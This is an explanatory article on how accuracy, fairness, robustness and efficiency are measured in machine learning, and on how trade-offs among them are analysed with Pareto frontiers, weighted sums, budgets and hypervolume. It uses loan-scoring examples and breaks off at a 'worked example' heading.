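# Fairness, robustness and efficiency as competing objectives in machine learning, and how their trade-offs are measured

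## What accuracy, fairness, robustness and efficiency mean as measurements

Machine learning is a way of building software that makes predictions. Developers fit a model to past examples whose outcomes they know, rather than writing rules by hand, and then apply the model to new cases. Lenders use such models to decide who gets credit, and websites use them to filter abusive comments. A model is usually judged by how often its predictions are right (accuracy). It also matters whether its mistakes fall more heavily on some groups of people than on others (fairness), whether it keeps working when conditions change or someone tampers with its inputs (robustness), and how much computing it needs (efficiency).

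Accuracy, fairness, robustness and efficiency can conflict. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) reviews cases in which a method for making models more robust widened the differences in accuracy between classes, and others in which a method for making models fairer left some groups more exposed to tampering. Showing such a trade-off requires measuring each quality, and the measurements depend on the choice of groups, attacks, test data and hardware. Some reported trade-offs come from those choices rather than from the prediction problem.

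This section illustrates most of the definitions with a model that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) built several such models in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, using data on nearly 400,000 loans made through Lending Club, a US platform that matched borrowers with investors. Each loan ended as either "fully paid" or "charged off", meaning the lender gave up on collecting it. A positive case here is a loan that the borrower repaid.

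### Accuracy and balanced accuracy

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct, and error is one minus accuracy. One of the models that Niewzwaag and colleagues trained, a transformer (a type of neural network) adapted to tables, had an accuracy of 82.4% on loans that were not in its training data. This is only slightly higher than the accuracy of predicting repayment for everybody, which would be right about 80% of the time because about 80% of the borrowers repaid.

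Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on positive cases and on negative cases. The transformer correctly classified 84.0% of the good loans and 75.9% of the defaults, for a balanced accuracy of 80.0%. Approving everybody correctly classifies 100% of the good loans and none of the defaults, for a balanced accuracy of 50%. The transformer's lead over this rule is therefore about 2 points in accuracy but 30 points in balanced accuracy.

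Both measures depend on the lender's threshold, the model score an applicant must pass to be approved. A third measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen repaid loan has a higher score than a randomly chosen default. The transformer's AUC was 0.905.

All three require known outcomes, and lenders don't know whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. *TabularBench* (2024), a robustness benchmark that also uses Lending Club data, contains only loans that the company approved and that reached a final status. An accuracy figure from these data therefore describes only applicants who had already been approved. Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, although missing a default typically costs a lender more than turning away a good borrower.

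### Fairness between groups

The Lending Club experiment reports no results by group, so here is an invented example with 1,000 applicants, 80% of whom would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, model predicts repayment | 612 | 90 |
| Would repay, model predicts default | 68 | 30 |
| Would default, model predicts repayment | 48 | 16 |
| Would default, model predicts default | 72 | 64 |
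| All applicants | 800 | 200 |

Ŷ is the prediction, Y is the true outcome, and G is the group. For both Ŷ and Y, 1 means repayment. P(A | B) is the share of people with property B who also have property A.

The **demographic parity gap** is the difference between the groups in the share of people who receive a positive prediction:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B) = 660/800 − 106/200 = 82.5% − 53% = 29.5 points.

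The **equal opportunity gap** looks only at people who would in fact repay, and compares their true positive rates:

Among cases whose true label is positive, the model predicts positive for 612 of 680 in group A (90%) and 90 of 120 in group B (75%). The difference in true positive rates, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B), is therefore 15 percentage points.

**Equalized odds** is a condition with two parts. The true positive rates must match, and so must the false positive rates, the shares of eventual defaulters whom the model would approve:

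Equalized odds is a fairness criterion that requires a classifier to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in groups A and B. Formally, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B) for both y = 1 and y = 0, where Ŷ is the predicted label, Y is the true label and G is the group.

The false positive rates in the table are 48/120 = 40% for group A and 16/80 = 20% for group B, so the model fails both parts.

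**Worst-group accuracy** is the accuracy on the group for which the model does worst:

the smaller of 684/800 and 154/200, that is, of 85.5% and 77%, which is 77%.

Overall accuracy in this example is 83.8%, close to group A's figure because group A supplies four fifths of the applicants.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity as replacements for demographic parity. Their main objection was that demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor when outcome rates differ between groups. In the table, a model that predicted every outcome perfectly would approve 85% of group A and 60% of group B, the shares who repay. Its equal opportunity gap would be zero, but its demographic parity gap would be 25 points, and closing that gap would require deliberate mistakes. They also point out that a lender could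 satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match.

Equal opportunity, however, assumes that repayment records show who deserved a loan. If members of group B defaulted more often because earlier lenders charged them higher interest, the measure counts rejecting such people as correct. Demographic parity does not use repayment records, so flawed records can't distort it, but it also ignores the information in sound ones.

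The pattern of the two error rates matters as well as the size of the gaps. In the loan table, group A has the higher approval rate among both good and bad borrowers, as one would expect if the model is simply more lenient toward group A. Setting a different threshold for each group might remove much of the difference. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) gives a different kind of example, in which one group has a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.2, while both rates are 0.4 for the other group. In that second group, people who merit a positive prediction are no more likely to get one than people who don't. The predictions therefore carry no information about which of its members merit one, and treating the group more leniently would not change that.

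Some researchers report gaps as a ratio instead of a difference. Group B's approval rate is 64% of group A's, which falls short of the "80% rule" that Hardt and colleagues mention from the legal literature. Cresswell uses accuracy disparity, the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups, which is 8.5 points in the table. A developer could reduce this disparity to zero by making the model less accurate for group A, without improving worst-group accuracy.

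All of these measures require a group label for each person in the test data. Such labels are often sensitive personal information, as Cresswell notes, and collecting them creates a privacy risk. Demographic parity needs only the labels and the predictions, but the other measures also need true outcomes, which are incomplete in the ways described above. Estimates for small groups are also noisy. With 120 good borrowers in group B, the 15-point equal opportunity gap has a standard error of about 4 points. None of the measures shows why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" because they use only the prediction, the outcome and the group. Two models that reach their decisions in very different ways can therefore have identical scores.

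### Robustness to tampering

Suppose an applicant who is going to default adjusts a few entries on the form until the model approves the loan. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the standard way of measuring resistance to this:

ρ(θ) = average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is an application, y is its true outcome, and θ is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. L is the loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. The formula takes the largest loss that any change in S can cause for each application, then averages those losses over all applications. A common choice of S allows each feature to change by at most ε.

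**Robust accuracy** is the share of test cases that the model gets right under every change in S. The **attack success rate** is the share of initially correct predictions that an attack makes wrong.

An attack is a procedure for finding the worst change. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates whether increasing or decreasing each feature would raise the loss, then moves every feature in that direction by the full ε in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and moves the input back within the limit whenever a step goes beyond it. DeepFool has no fixed limit and looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction.

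Niewzwaag and colleagues tested their loan models against FGSM, PGD and DeepFool. They rescaled the features to between 0 and 1, set ε to 0.1 for FGSM and PGD, and let the attacks alter only what an applicant might plausibly misstate, such as income or existing debt. The attacks pushed the models toward predicting repayment for applicants who would later default. The transformer's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 80.4% under both FGSM and PGD, and to 77.4% under DeepFool.

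Accuracy fell by only two points because the attack targeted a minority of the loans. Under FGSM, the share of defaults that the model caught dropped from 75.9% to 65.6%. The attack success rate is therefore about 2% as a share of all correct predictions, but about 14% as a share of the defaults the model had caught, which is the figure a lender worried about fraud would want.

**Adversarial training** is the main defense. In the version that Mądry and colleagues describe, each training step attacks the current model, then updates its weights on the altered examples, so that the model learns to minimize the worst-case loss in the formula above. Niewzwaag and colleagues used a milder version, in which altered examples made up a fifth of the training data. Both methods are called adversarial training, but a loss of clean accuracy found with one may not appear with the other.

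A measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound. As Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, explain, calculating the exact value is generally intractable, so researchers run attacks and count the survivors. A surviving prediction may be truly safe, or the attack may have been too weak to break it. A stronger attack can lower the figure but never raise it. (Some methods prove that no allowed change can flip a given prediction. These certificates give a lower bound, often far below the true value.)

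A defense with high robust accuracy may be strong, or may only have been tested against a weak attack. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts a prediction as broken if any of them succeeds. It found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for almost every defense it covered. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, have since assembled larger collections of attacks that match or beat AutoAttack on most of the image classifiers they tested.

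In the loan experiment, the transformer scored 84.6% on unaltered applications and 89.8% on attacked ones after adversarial training with FGSM. True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave the input unchanged. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the attack shifts a few features by a fixed amount, and that the model learned to recognize the shift, which made altered defaults easier to spot. So the 89.8% is the accuracy on one particular altered test set, and an attacker who knew about the defense would use a different attack.

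Robust accuracy needs a stated limit on the size of the permitted change as well as an attack procedure, and the choice of limit can affect which model looks best. Scionis and colleagues recommend plotting robust accuracy against the size of the change, because the curves for two models may cross. When they moved away from the usual limit on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, 17 defenses shifted by at least five places in the ranking under one common measure of the size of a change.

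Which features an attacker can change is also debatable for loans. *TabularBench* treats 19 of its 47 Lending Club features as fixed because the company controls them, which leaves 28 that can change. Niewzwaag and colleagues allowed changes to only six. Robust accuracies from the two studies therefore measure robustness to different sets of changes, even though the loans come from the same company. Neither figure measures how likely people are to attempt such a lie, or whether a routine document check would catch it.

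### Robustness to changed conditions

The other main kind of robustness is robustness to distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on that no attacker has caused. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, distinguish three forms. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, as when a lender starts to attract younger applicants. In label shift, the share of positive outcomes changes, as when fewer borrowers repay. In concept shift, the link between input and outcome changes, so the same application carries a different risk, perhaps because of a recession. Real shifts usually mix all three in unknown proportions.

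Their measure is the **shift gap**:

shift gap = accuracy on the new population − accuracy on the training population,

with both accuracies taken on cases the model has not seen. One of their 15 tasks is to predict repayment of home-equity credit lines, where the new population differs from the old in its estimated level of risk. The gap for a well-tuned conventional model was −22.58 points, the second largest in the benchmark.

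Part of such a drop may come from a change in the mix of classes rather than from the model getting worse. The Lending Club transformer correctly identifies 84.0% of good loans and 75.9% of defaults. If those rates stayed the same while the share of borrowers who repay fell from 80% to 50%, accuracy would fall from 82.4% to 80.0%, but balanced accuracy would not change.

The choice of measure can matter far more than that. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, pretrained on large collections of tables, on three of the same tasks, including the home-equity one, and found AUC gaps between 0.003 and 0.060. The models differ, so the comparison is imperfect. But AUC doesn't depend on the threshold or the share of people who repay, and Gardner and colleagues found that shift gaps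 in accuracy closely track changes in that share. Thresholds and base rates probably explain a good part of the 22-point drop, and the model may still rank borrowers from safe to risky nearly as well as before.

The new population may also just be harder to predict. In *WILDS*, a benchmark of shifts found in real applications, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) argue that the appropriate baseline is a model both trained and tested on data from the new population. If even that model does poorly, the shift is not the cause. The formula for the shift gap uses the training population as its baseline, so it cannot separate the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the new population. The formula is popular because the better baseline needs a large set of labeled cases from the new population.

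Koh and colleagues also treat worst-group accuracy as a measure of robustness, because the population might one day consist entirely of the group the model handles worst. A standard model for detecting toxic online comments had an average accuracy of 92.2% but a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%. The same number can therefore be reported as "fairness" in one paper and "robustness" in another, so a study that finds the two improving together may have measured nearly the same thing twice.

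Measuring a shift gap requires outcomes from the new population, which a lender doesn't have until the loans have run their course. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm about a batch of new cases without needing their outcomes. It aims to flag harmful shifts and ignore benign ones, in which the inputs look different but the predictions remain accurate, but it doesn't estimate accuracy. Sampling noise can also produce a gap. In Gardner and colleagues' task of predicting voter turnout in a new region, the gap was −2.58 points with a standard error of 1.6, so chance could account for it. Each shift gap also covers only the change that was tested.

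Some benchmarks instead apply random damage to the inputs, such as noise or blur in images. Croce and colleagues average accuracy over types and severities of damage. This average measures typical performance under the chosen types of damage but doesn't guarantee performance in the worst case.

### Efficiency

Efficiency has no single definition, and the common measures count different things.

| Measure | What it counts | What to report with it | What it leaves out |
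|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | The numbers a model learned in training | The model's design | How often the model uses each number |
| Arithmetic operations (FLOPs) | Additions and multiplications per prediction | Input size and counting rule | Time spent moving data; how much work can run in parallel |
| Latency | Time from request to answer | Hardware, software and number of cases handled at once | Speed on any other set-up |
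| Memory | Peak storage needed while running | Hardware, number format and input size | Speed |
| Energy | Electricity used | Hardware and which equipment the meter covers | Speed; use on other machines |
| Price per task | Money paid for one finished task | Provider, date and what counts as finished | The provider's actual costs |

For example, one of the loan models, the neural network that Niewzwaag and colleagues used, has three hidden layers of 150 units each. Every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so there are 2 × 150 × 150 = 45,000 weights between these layers. Each prediction uses each of those weights once, in one multiplication and one addition. Researchers who count a multiply-add as one operation get 45,000 operations, while those who count it as two get 90,000. *Design Automation for Fast, Lightweight, and Effective Deep Learning Models* (2022) lists this inconsistency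 as a drawback of FLOPs, along with the fact that they leave out memory access.

Parameter and operation counts are easy to compare across laboratories because they don't depend on a particular machine, but one can change without the other. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) gives the example of a larger input, which increases the amount of computation but not the parameter count. *The Framework Tax* (2023) notes that reusing the same weights in several places reduces the parameter count but not the amount of computation. Latency and energy figures mean little unless the hardware is named. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) adds that any efficiency measure may refer either to training a model or to running it. A method such as adversarial training can greatly increase the computation needed for training without adding any to each later prediction.

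Memory is often a hard limit. Some of the pretrained models that Loza and colleagues tested process the training data again each time they make predictions, so they need more memory for larger datasets. One of them, LimiX, could handle a table of 11,807 rows on a 47-gigabyte NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada graphics processor only after the researchers reduced the training data and split up the work.

Pruning and quantization are two common ways to reduce the memory or computation a trained model needs. Pruning removes weights, usually those closest to zero, on the assumption that they contribute least. Quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits, and some versions do the same for the model's intermediate values. Storing the 45,000 weights above with 8 bits each instead of 32 reduces their size from 180 kilobytes to 45. It also rounds them, because an 8-bit number can have only 256 different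 values. If the weights run from −1 to 1, each one moves to the nearest of 256 evenly spaced points, a change of at most about 0.004. Neither method is certain to make the model faster. Pruned weights often remain in the table as zeros, and the processor still multiplies by them unless its software can skip them. Quantizing to 8 bits saves time only on hardware that can calculate with 8-bit numbers or that spends much of its time fetching weights from memory.

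## How the measurements are combined into a trade-off analysis

After measuring several models on the same test data, an analyst has a row of scores for each model and needs a way to compare the rows. The examples below use three invented loan models scored on two objectives, and lower scores are better on both.

| Model | Error | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 12 points |
| E | 14% | 9 points |
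| C | 15% | 4 points |

### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

One model **dominates** another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Emmerich and Deutz (2018), in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*, write this formally for m objectives that should all be as small as possible:

x dominates y if fᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(y) for every i from 1 to m, and fⱼ(x) < fⱼ(y) for at least one j.

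Here fᵢ(x) is the score of model x on objective i. Suppose a fourth model, D, has an error of 16% and a gap of 13 points. A, E and C all dominate it, so anyone who cares only about these two numbers has no reason to choose D, however they weigh accuracy against fairness. Because dominance doesn't weigh the objectives against each other, it can't settle the choice between A, E and C, each of which beats each of the others on one objective.

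The **Pareto frontier** is the set of models that no attainable model dominates. A, E and C form the frontier of the four models here, but further training might produce a model that dominates all three, so a frontier drawn from trained models is only an estimate of the true one. Dominance also doesn't depend on the size of a difference, so a model with an error of 10.1% and a gap of 1 point would not dominate A, although almost anyone would prefer it.

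### Weighted sums

The simplest way to choose between undominated models is to add up their scores with weights:

score = w × error + (1 − w) × gap,

where w is between 0 and 1 and the lowest score wins. As long as every weight is positive, the winner is never a dominated model, because any model that dominated it would have a lower score. The reverse does not hold, since some undominated models never win.

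E is one of them. It beats A only if 14w + 9(1 − w) < 10w + 12(1 − w), which means w < 3/7, or about 0.43. It beats C only if 14w + 9(1 − w) < 15w + 4(1 − w), which means w > 5/6, or about 0.83. No weight meets both conditions, so an analyst who tried every weight would never find E. C wins when w is below 8/13 (about 0.62), and A wins when it is above.

On a graph of gap against error, the straight line from A to C passes through a gap of 5.6 points at an error of 14%. E has the same error but a gap of 9 points, so it lies above the line. Weighted sums find only models on the convex envelope, which has the shape of a string pulled tight around the low-error, low-gap side of the points. If the whole frontier bulges toward low error and low gap, it is the same as the envelope, and weighted sums can reach all of it. *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) gives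 a condition for this when the objectives are the losses of different groups. Every loss must be convex (bowl-shaped) in the model's weights, and at least one must be strictly convex. Simple models such as logistic regression have convex losses, but neural networks generally don't.

Weighted sums often miss part of the frontier. *Multi-criteria Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis* (2011) proves that, for large numbers of points scattered at random over a square, weighted sums can reach on average only between half and five sixths of the undominated points. In experiments the share was close to 0.7. Trained models are not random points, so the share for a real set of models could be quite different.

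Whether missing E matters depends on whether the lender can assign applicants to models at random. If it applied model A to a random 20% of applicants and model C to the rest, its expected error would be 14% and its gap 5.6 points (or less, if the two models favor different groups). This mixture dominates E. But two identical applicants could then get different decisions, which a lender may be unwilling or unable to defend. Without the mixture, E is a reasonable choice for a lender that wants a gap below 10 points.

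Another kind of weighting can select E. The Chebyshev method, which Emmerich and Deutz also describe, measures how far each model falls short of the best value on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and picks the model whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. The best values here are an error of 10% and a gap of 4 points. With weights of 0.6 on error and 0.4 on the gap, the largest weighted shortfalls are 3.2 for A, 2.4 for E and 3.0 for C, so the method picks E.

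### Budgets

An analyst can also set a limit on the gap, rather than weight it, and minimize error among the models that comply. Textbooks call this the ε-constraint method, where ε is the limit. A limit of 10 points excludes A, and E has the lower error of the remaining two. Any limit of at least 4 but below 9 points selects C, at least 9 but below 12 selects E, and 12 or more selects A. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position* that varying the limit can reach every point on the frontier, including those that weighted sums miss.

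A budget is also easier to interpret than a weight. An outsider can check whether a gap is at most 10 points, but a weight of 0.6 implies no particular gap until someone has trained the model. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate the difference with a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They trained it with 20 different fixed penalties spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or lower, and the six largest raised it to 75% or higher. They then used a method that targets the budget directly, raising the penalty during training while the model breaks the limit and lowering it once the model meets the limit with room to spare. This method hit the target in 15 of the 20 settings they tried, with an accuracy of 84%, compared with 74% for the closest fixed penalty. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found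 a fixed penalty that worked, so the experiment is evidence about the effort of tuning penalties, not about what results penalties can achieve.

One problem with budgets is that the cutoff is sharp, so E meets a budget of 9 points but not one of 8.9. A model that meets the budget on its training data may exceed it on new people. The solver may also fail to find the best model within the budget. Liu and Vicente, in *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning*, ran a series of evenly spaced fairness budgets on synthetic data and found that 70–80% of the resulting models were dominated by others in the series. Because their problem was convex, exact solutions would have traced out the frontier, so the solver probably stopped short of the optimum. Plotting every point from such a series would mix real trade-offs with solver failures.

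### Hypervolume

Weights and budgets each select a single model, while **hypervolume** scores a model or a set of models. The analyst picks a reference point with a bad score on each objective, then measures the region of outcomes that fall between the reference point and at least one model in the set on every objective. With two objectives, this region is an area, and a larger area is better.

With a reference point of (20, 20), meaning 20% error and a 20-point gap, A covers a rectangle of (20 − 10) × (20 − 12) = 80. C covers (20 − 15) × (20 − 4) = 80, so the two tie. Other reference points break the tie in different ways:

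| Reference point (error, gap) | A | E | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 20) | 80 | 66 | 80 | A and C |
| (30, 20) | 160 | 176 | 240 | C |
| (16, 16) | 24 | 14 | 12 | A |
| (15.5, 12.8) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 4.4 | E |

Moving the reference error from 20% to 30% makes every rectangle 10 percentage points wider. C gains the most area because its rectangle is the tallest. Each of the three models comes first under at least one of these reference points, even though the models themselves haven't changed.

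The last row follows a common convention. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) sets the reference point beyond the undominated models' worst score on each objective, by a tenth of the range between their best and worst scores. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but the result then depends on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose someone adds a model that few people would want, with an error of 9% and a gap of 30 points. Its error is the lowest, so it is undominated and the reference point moves to (15.6, 32.6). A now scores about 115, E 38 and C 17, so A leads by a wide margin, whereas E led narrowly before the model was added.

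The hypervolume of a set of models counts overlapping regions once. With the reference point (20, 20), A, E and C together cover 123, of which E adds only 3. Changing the reference point can also reverse the ranking of whole sets. In an example from *Dominance Move* (2017), one set leads another by 44 to 40 with one reference point and trails by 48 to 49 with a slightly different one. The ranking can't reverse when one set clearly dominates the other, as long as the reference point is bad enough to include all the models. This consistency with dominance is the main reason researchers like the measure. A published hypervolume is hard to interpret without its reference point, but many papers leave it out. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) reviewed 48 software engineering studies that used hypervolume and could not determine the reference point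 in 23 of them.

### Adding more objectives

Suppose the lender also cares about latency, and that A takes 40 milliseconds per prediction, E takes 30, C takes 50 and D takes 5. D still has the highest error and the largest gap of the four, but it is the fastest, so no other model dominates it any longer and it joins the frontier. It would join even at 29.9 milliseconds, though a difference of 0.1 milliseconds from E could easily be measurement noise.

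As the number of objectives grows, one model is less likely to dominate another. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) considers two models whose scores on m objectives are unrelated. One dominates the other only if it wins all m comparisons, and the probability that either does so is 1/2^(m−1), which is 1/2 for two objectives, 1/4 for three and 1/512 for ten. In the paper's experiments on randomly generated problems, less than 5% of solutions were undominated with two objectives, about 50% with seven, and more than 99% with twenty.

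A fairness audit that measures gaps in approval rates, true positive rates and false positive rates for each of sex, race and age already has nine objectives. A bound in *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) implies that among n models with unrelated scores on m objectives, the average number of dominated models is at most n(n − 1)/2^m. For 20 models and nine objectives, this is 0.74, so a typical comparison would eliminate one model or none. Dominance is more common when fairness gaps rise and fall together, as they often do in practice, and rarer when objectives conflict. In either case, the claim that no other model dominates a given model is weak when there are many objectives.

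### A framework that scores whole frontiers

With more than three objectives, an analyst can no longer plot the frontier directly. *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework for Analyzing Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs* (Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues, 2025) proposes summarizing it with five measures. These apply to "systems", which are collections of models or settings that balance accuracy and fairness differently and that a user can choose between.

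| Property | Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence and diversity | Hypervolume | As above, with all scores between 0 and 1 |
| Capacity | Number of undominated models | Divided by the highest number among the systems compared |
| Capacity | Share of undominated models | Undominated models divided by all models in the system |
| Diversity | Uniformity | High when the undominated models all have similar numbers of close neighbors |
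| Diversity | Average spread | The system's range on each objective as a share of the full frontier's range, averaged |

Convergence means closeness to the true frontier. Since that frontier is usually unknown, the framework doesn't measure convergence separately and relies on hypervolume to reflect it. The framework then plots the five measures on a radar chart, one per spoke. Connecting the values gives a pentagon, and its area, rescaled to a maximum of 1, serves as an overall score.

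In one test, Özbulak and colleagues used 3,300 eye scans to compare two systems for detecting glaucoma, each containing 25 models. They trained one system to reduce differences in error rates between men and women, and the other to reduce them between Asian, Black and White patients, then evaluated both on accuracy and on both kinds of gap. The gender-trained system had the higher hypervolume (0.76 to 0.73), but the race-trained system had the larger area (0.35 to 0.28), mainly because more of its models were undominated. Özbulak and colleagues judged the race-trained system to be better. The two measures disagreed more in a simulated comparison, where one system had a hypervolume of 0.24 and an area of 0.12, while the other had a hypervolume of only 0.09 and an area of 0.43.

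Hypervolume seems the better guide in these cases. Özbulak and colleagues describe it as the more reliable measure, and counts of undominated models are weak evidence of how good the models are. In the glaucoma test, the last model in each system had no gap between groups but an accuracy of 54%. About 53% of the patients had glaucoma, so a model that diagnosed it in everybody would do about as well. Such a model can be undominated because no gap can be smaller than zero, and it then adds to the system's capacity and spread. Capacity also tends to rise when an analyst adds objectives, for the reasons given above.

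Another weakness of the area is that it depends on the order of the spokes, because each pair of neighboring spokes contributes the product of their two values. Swapping the share of undominated models with uniformity would raise the glaucoma scores from 0.28 and 0.35 to about 0.34 and 0.41. The ranking stays the same in this case, but it might change with other values. The framework reports the five measures both in a table and as an area, and the table is more informative.

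### Choosing what goes on the axes

All of these methods take the objectives as given, but a model that is undominated on one pair of axes may be dominated on another. Suppose one model has an error of 10% for one group and 20% for the other, and a second model has an error of 20% for both. Neither dominates if the axes are overall error and the gap in error between groups, because the first has lower overall error and the second has no gap. The first dominates if the axes are the two groups' errors, because the second is worse for one group and no better for the other. Tanji and colleagues found this pattern in employment data with men and women as the groups. As they varied the strength of a fairness penalty, the models moved well away from the frontier of the two groups' losses, which means that other models would have done better for at least one group without doing worse for the other.

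In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) argue that the axes should show what decisions are worth to the people involved. Their first axis is the decision-maker's utility, such as a lender's expected profit. For the second, they assign the applicant a benefit or harm for each combination of decision and outcome, then average these within each group. A "social planner", who stands for a regulator or the public interest, judges the group averages by a theory of justice. An egalitarian planner wants a small difference between groups, while a Rawlsian planner, after the philosopher John Rawls, wants the worse-off group to do as well as possible.

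Accuracy is the special case in which all correct decisions are equally valuable and all mistakes equally bad. If a lender earns 1 unit on a repaid loan, loses 4 on a default and gets nothing from a rejection, it maximizes profit by approving only applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying. Maximizing accuracy would mean approving everyone above 50%. Gupta and colleagues took the best rules for accuracy and equal opportunity on a German credit dataset and plotted them on the new axes. As this difference would suggest, the rules covered only a small and often inferior part of what was possible.

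In this dataset, the size of the trade-off depended heavily on which theory of justice defined fairness. With a separate approval rule for each group, the lender could satisfy the Rawlsian planner and keep about 98% of its maximum profit. Removing all inequality between the groups, as the egalitarian planner would like, left it with less than 75%.

Gupta and colleagues also tested rules that approve applicants near the threshold at random, with a probability that rises with their score. Like the mixture of A and C above, these rules can fill gaps in the frontier. Under the egalitarian standard, randomness raised hypervolume (as a share of its maximum) from 0.18 to 0.35 on the German training data when both groups had the same rule. On new applicants, the gain was much smaller with a shared rule (0.29 to 0.31) but large with separate rules for each group (0.63 to 0.96). Under the Rawlsian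 standard, randomness made little difference.

The proposal's weak point is that somebody has to put a number on the harm of a rejected application. Gupta and colleagues accept that people may dispute these numbers, and recommend involving those affected and checking how much the results depend on them. But anyone who uses accuracy in the analysis also assigns values to mistakes, though less visibly.

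### When to use a single score

A composite score can give very different models the same value. With equal weights on error and gap, A (10% error, 12-point gap) scores 11, and so does a model with 20% error and a 2-point gap. A reader who sees only the score can't tell which model it describes or whether that model breaks a legal limit.

Sometimes the measurements have to be combined into a single score. A program that searches through thousands of model designs needs a rule for choosing between two candidates, and a lender must eventually deploy one model even if twenty are undominated. A single score is also reasonable when the relative weights of the objectives are known, for example because every objective is a cost in dollars. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* points out that in that case the analyst might as well optimize the weighted total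 from the start and skip the frontier.

Researchers disagree about whether to set priorities before or after seeing the frontier. Gupta and colleagues prefer afterward, because a fairness limit set in advance may turn out to sacrifice a lot of accuracy, or be much looser than necessary. Ramirez and colleagues worry that requirements will be weakened without anyone noticing. A developer who lowers a fairness penalty to gain some accuracy can describe the change as routine tuning, while everyone can see when a stated limit is relaxed. The two views apply to different situations. If a law or contract sets the limit, it should be treated as a budget from the beginning and not moved, however much accuracy is lost in meeting it. Where no such limit exists, people can hardly say how much accuracy they would give up for a smaller fairness gap until they know the options.

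## Theory of when fairness costs accuracy

The frontier of a set of trained models depends partly on how well their developers trained them. Theorists remove this influence by assuming that the decision-maker knows each person's true probability of a positive outcome. They can then calculate the highest accuracy that any rule could reach within a given fairness limit. Any remaining loss of accuracy comes from the population and the information available about it.

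### The most accurate rule within a fairness limit

If an applicant would repay a loan with probability p, approval is correct with probability p and rejection with probability 1 − p. Approving the applicant rather than rejecting them therefore changes the expected number of correct decisions by 2p − 1. A lender that cares only about accuracy approves everyone with p above 1/2.

Under a fairness limit, the lender must also consider how each approval changes the demographic parity gap. Let group 1 be the group with the higher approval rate and group 0 the other, and let n₁ and n₀ be their shares of the population. Let t be the accuracy the lender gives up per unit reduction in the gap. Approving someone in group 1 widens the gap in proportion to 1/n₁, because one approval changes a small group's rate more than a large group's. The approval is worthwhile only if 2p − 1 > t/n₁. Approving someone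 in group 0 narrows the gap, so the condition is 2p − 1 > −t/n₀.

For equal opportunity, an approval affects the gap only if the person would repay. Let q₁ and q₀ be the shares of the whole population who belong to each group and would repay. The conditions become 2p − 1 > tp/q₁ and 2p − 1 > −tp/q₀. Solving for p gives a threshold for each group:

| Limit on | Approve in group 1 if | Approve in group 0 if |
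|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | p > 1/2 + t/(2n₁) | p > 1/2 − t/(2n₀) |
| Equal opportunity gap | p > 1/(2 − t/q₁) | p > 1/(2 + t/q₀) |

The lender uses the smallest t that brings the gap within the limit. If the most accurate rule already meets the limit, t is zero and the lender loses no accuracy. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) prove in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* that no other rule that meets the same limit is more accurate. Their proof adapts the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about choosing the most powerful statistical test.

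They also prove that the frontier is convex, so each further point of fairness lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. When probabilities vary smoothly across applicants, the first people affected have p close to 1/2. The lender is nearly as likely to be right whichever way it decides about them, so a small reduction in the gap barely lowers accuracy. Convexity also means that weighted sums can reach every point on this theoretical frontier, although they can miss good models in a finite collection.

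### A worked example

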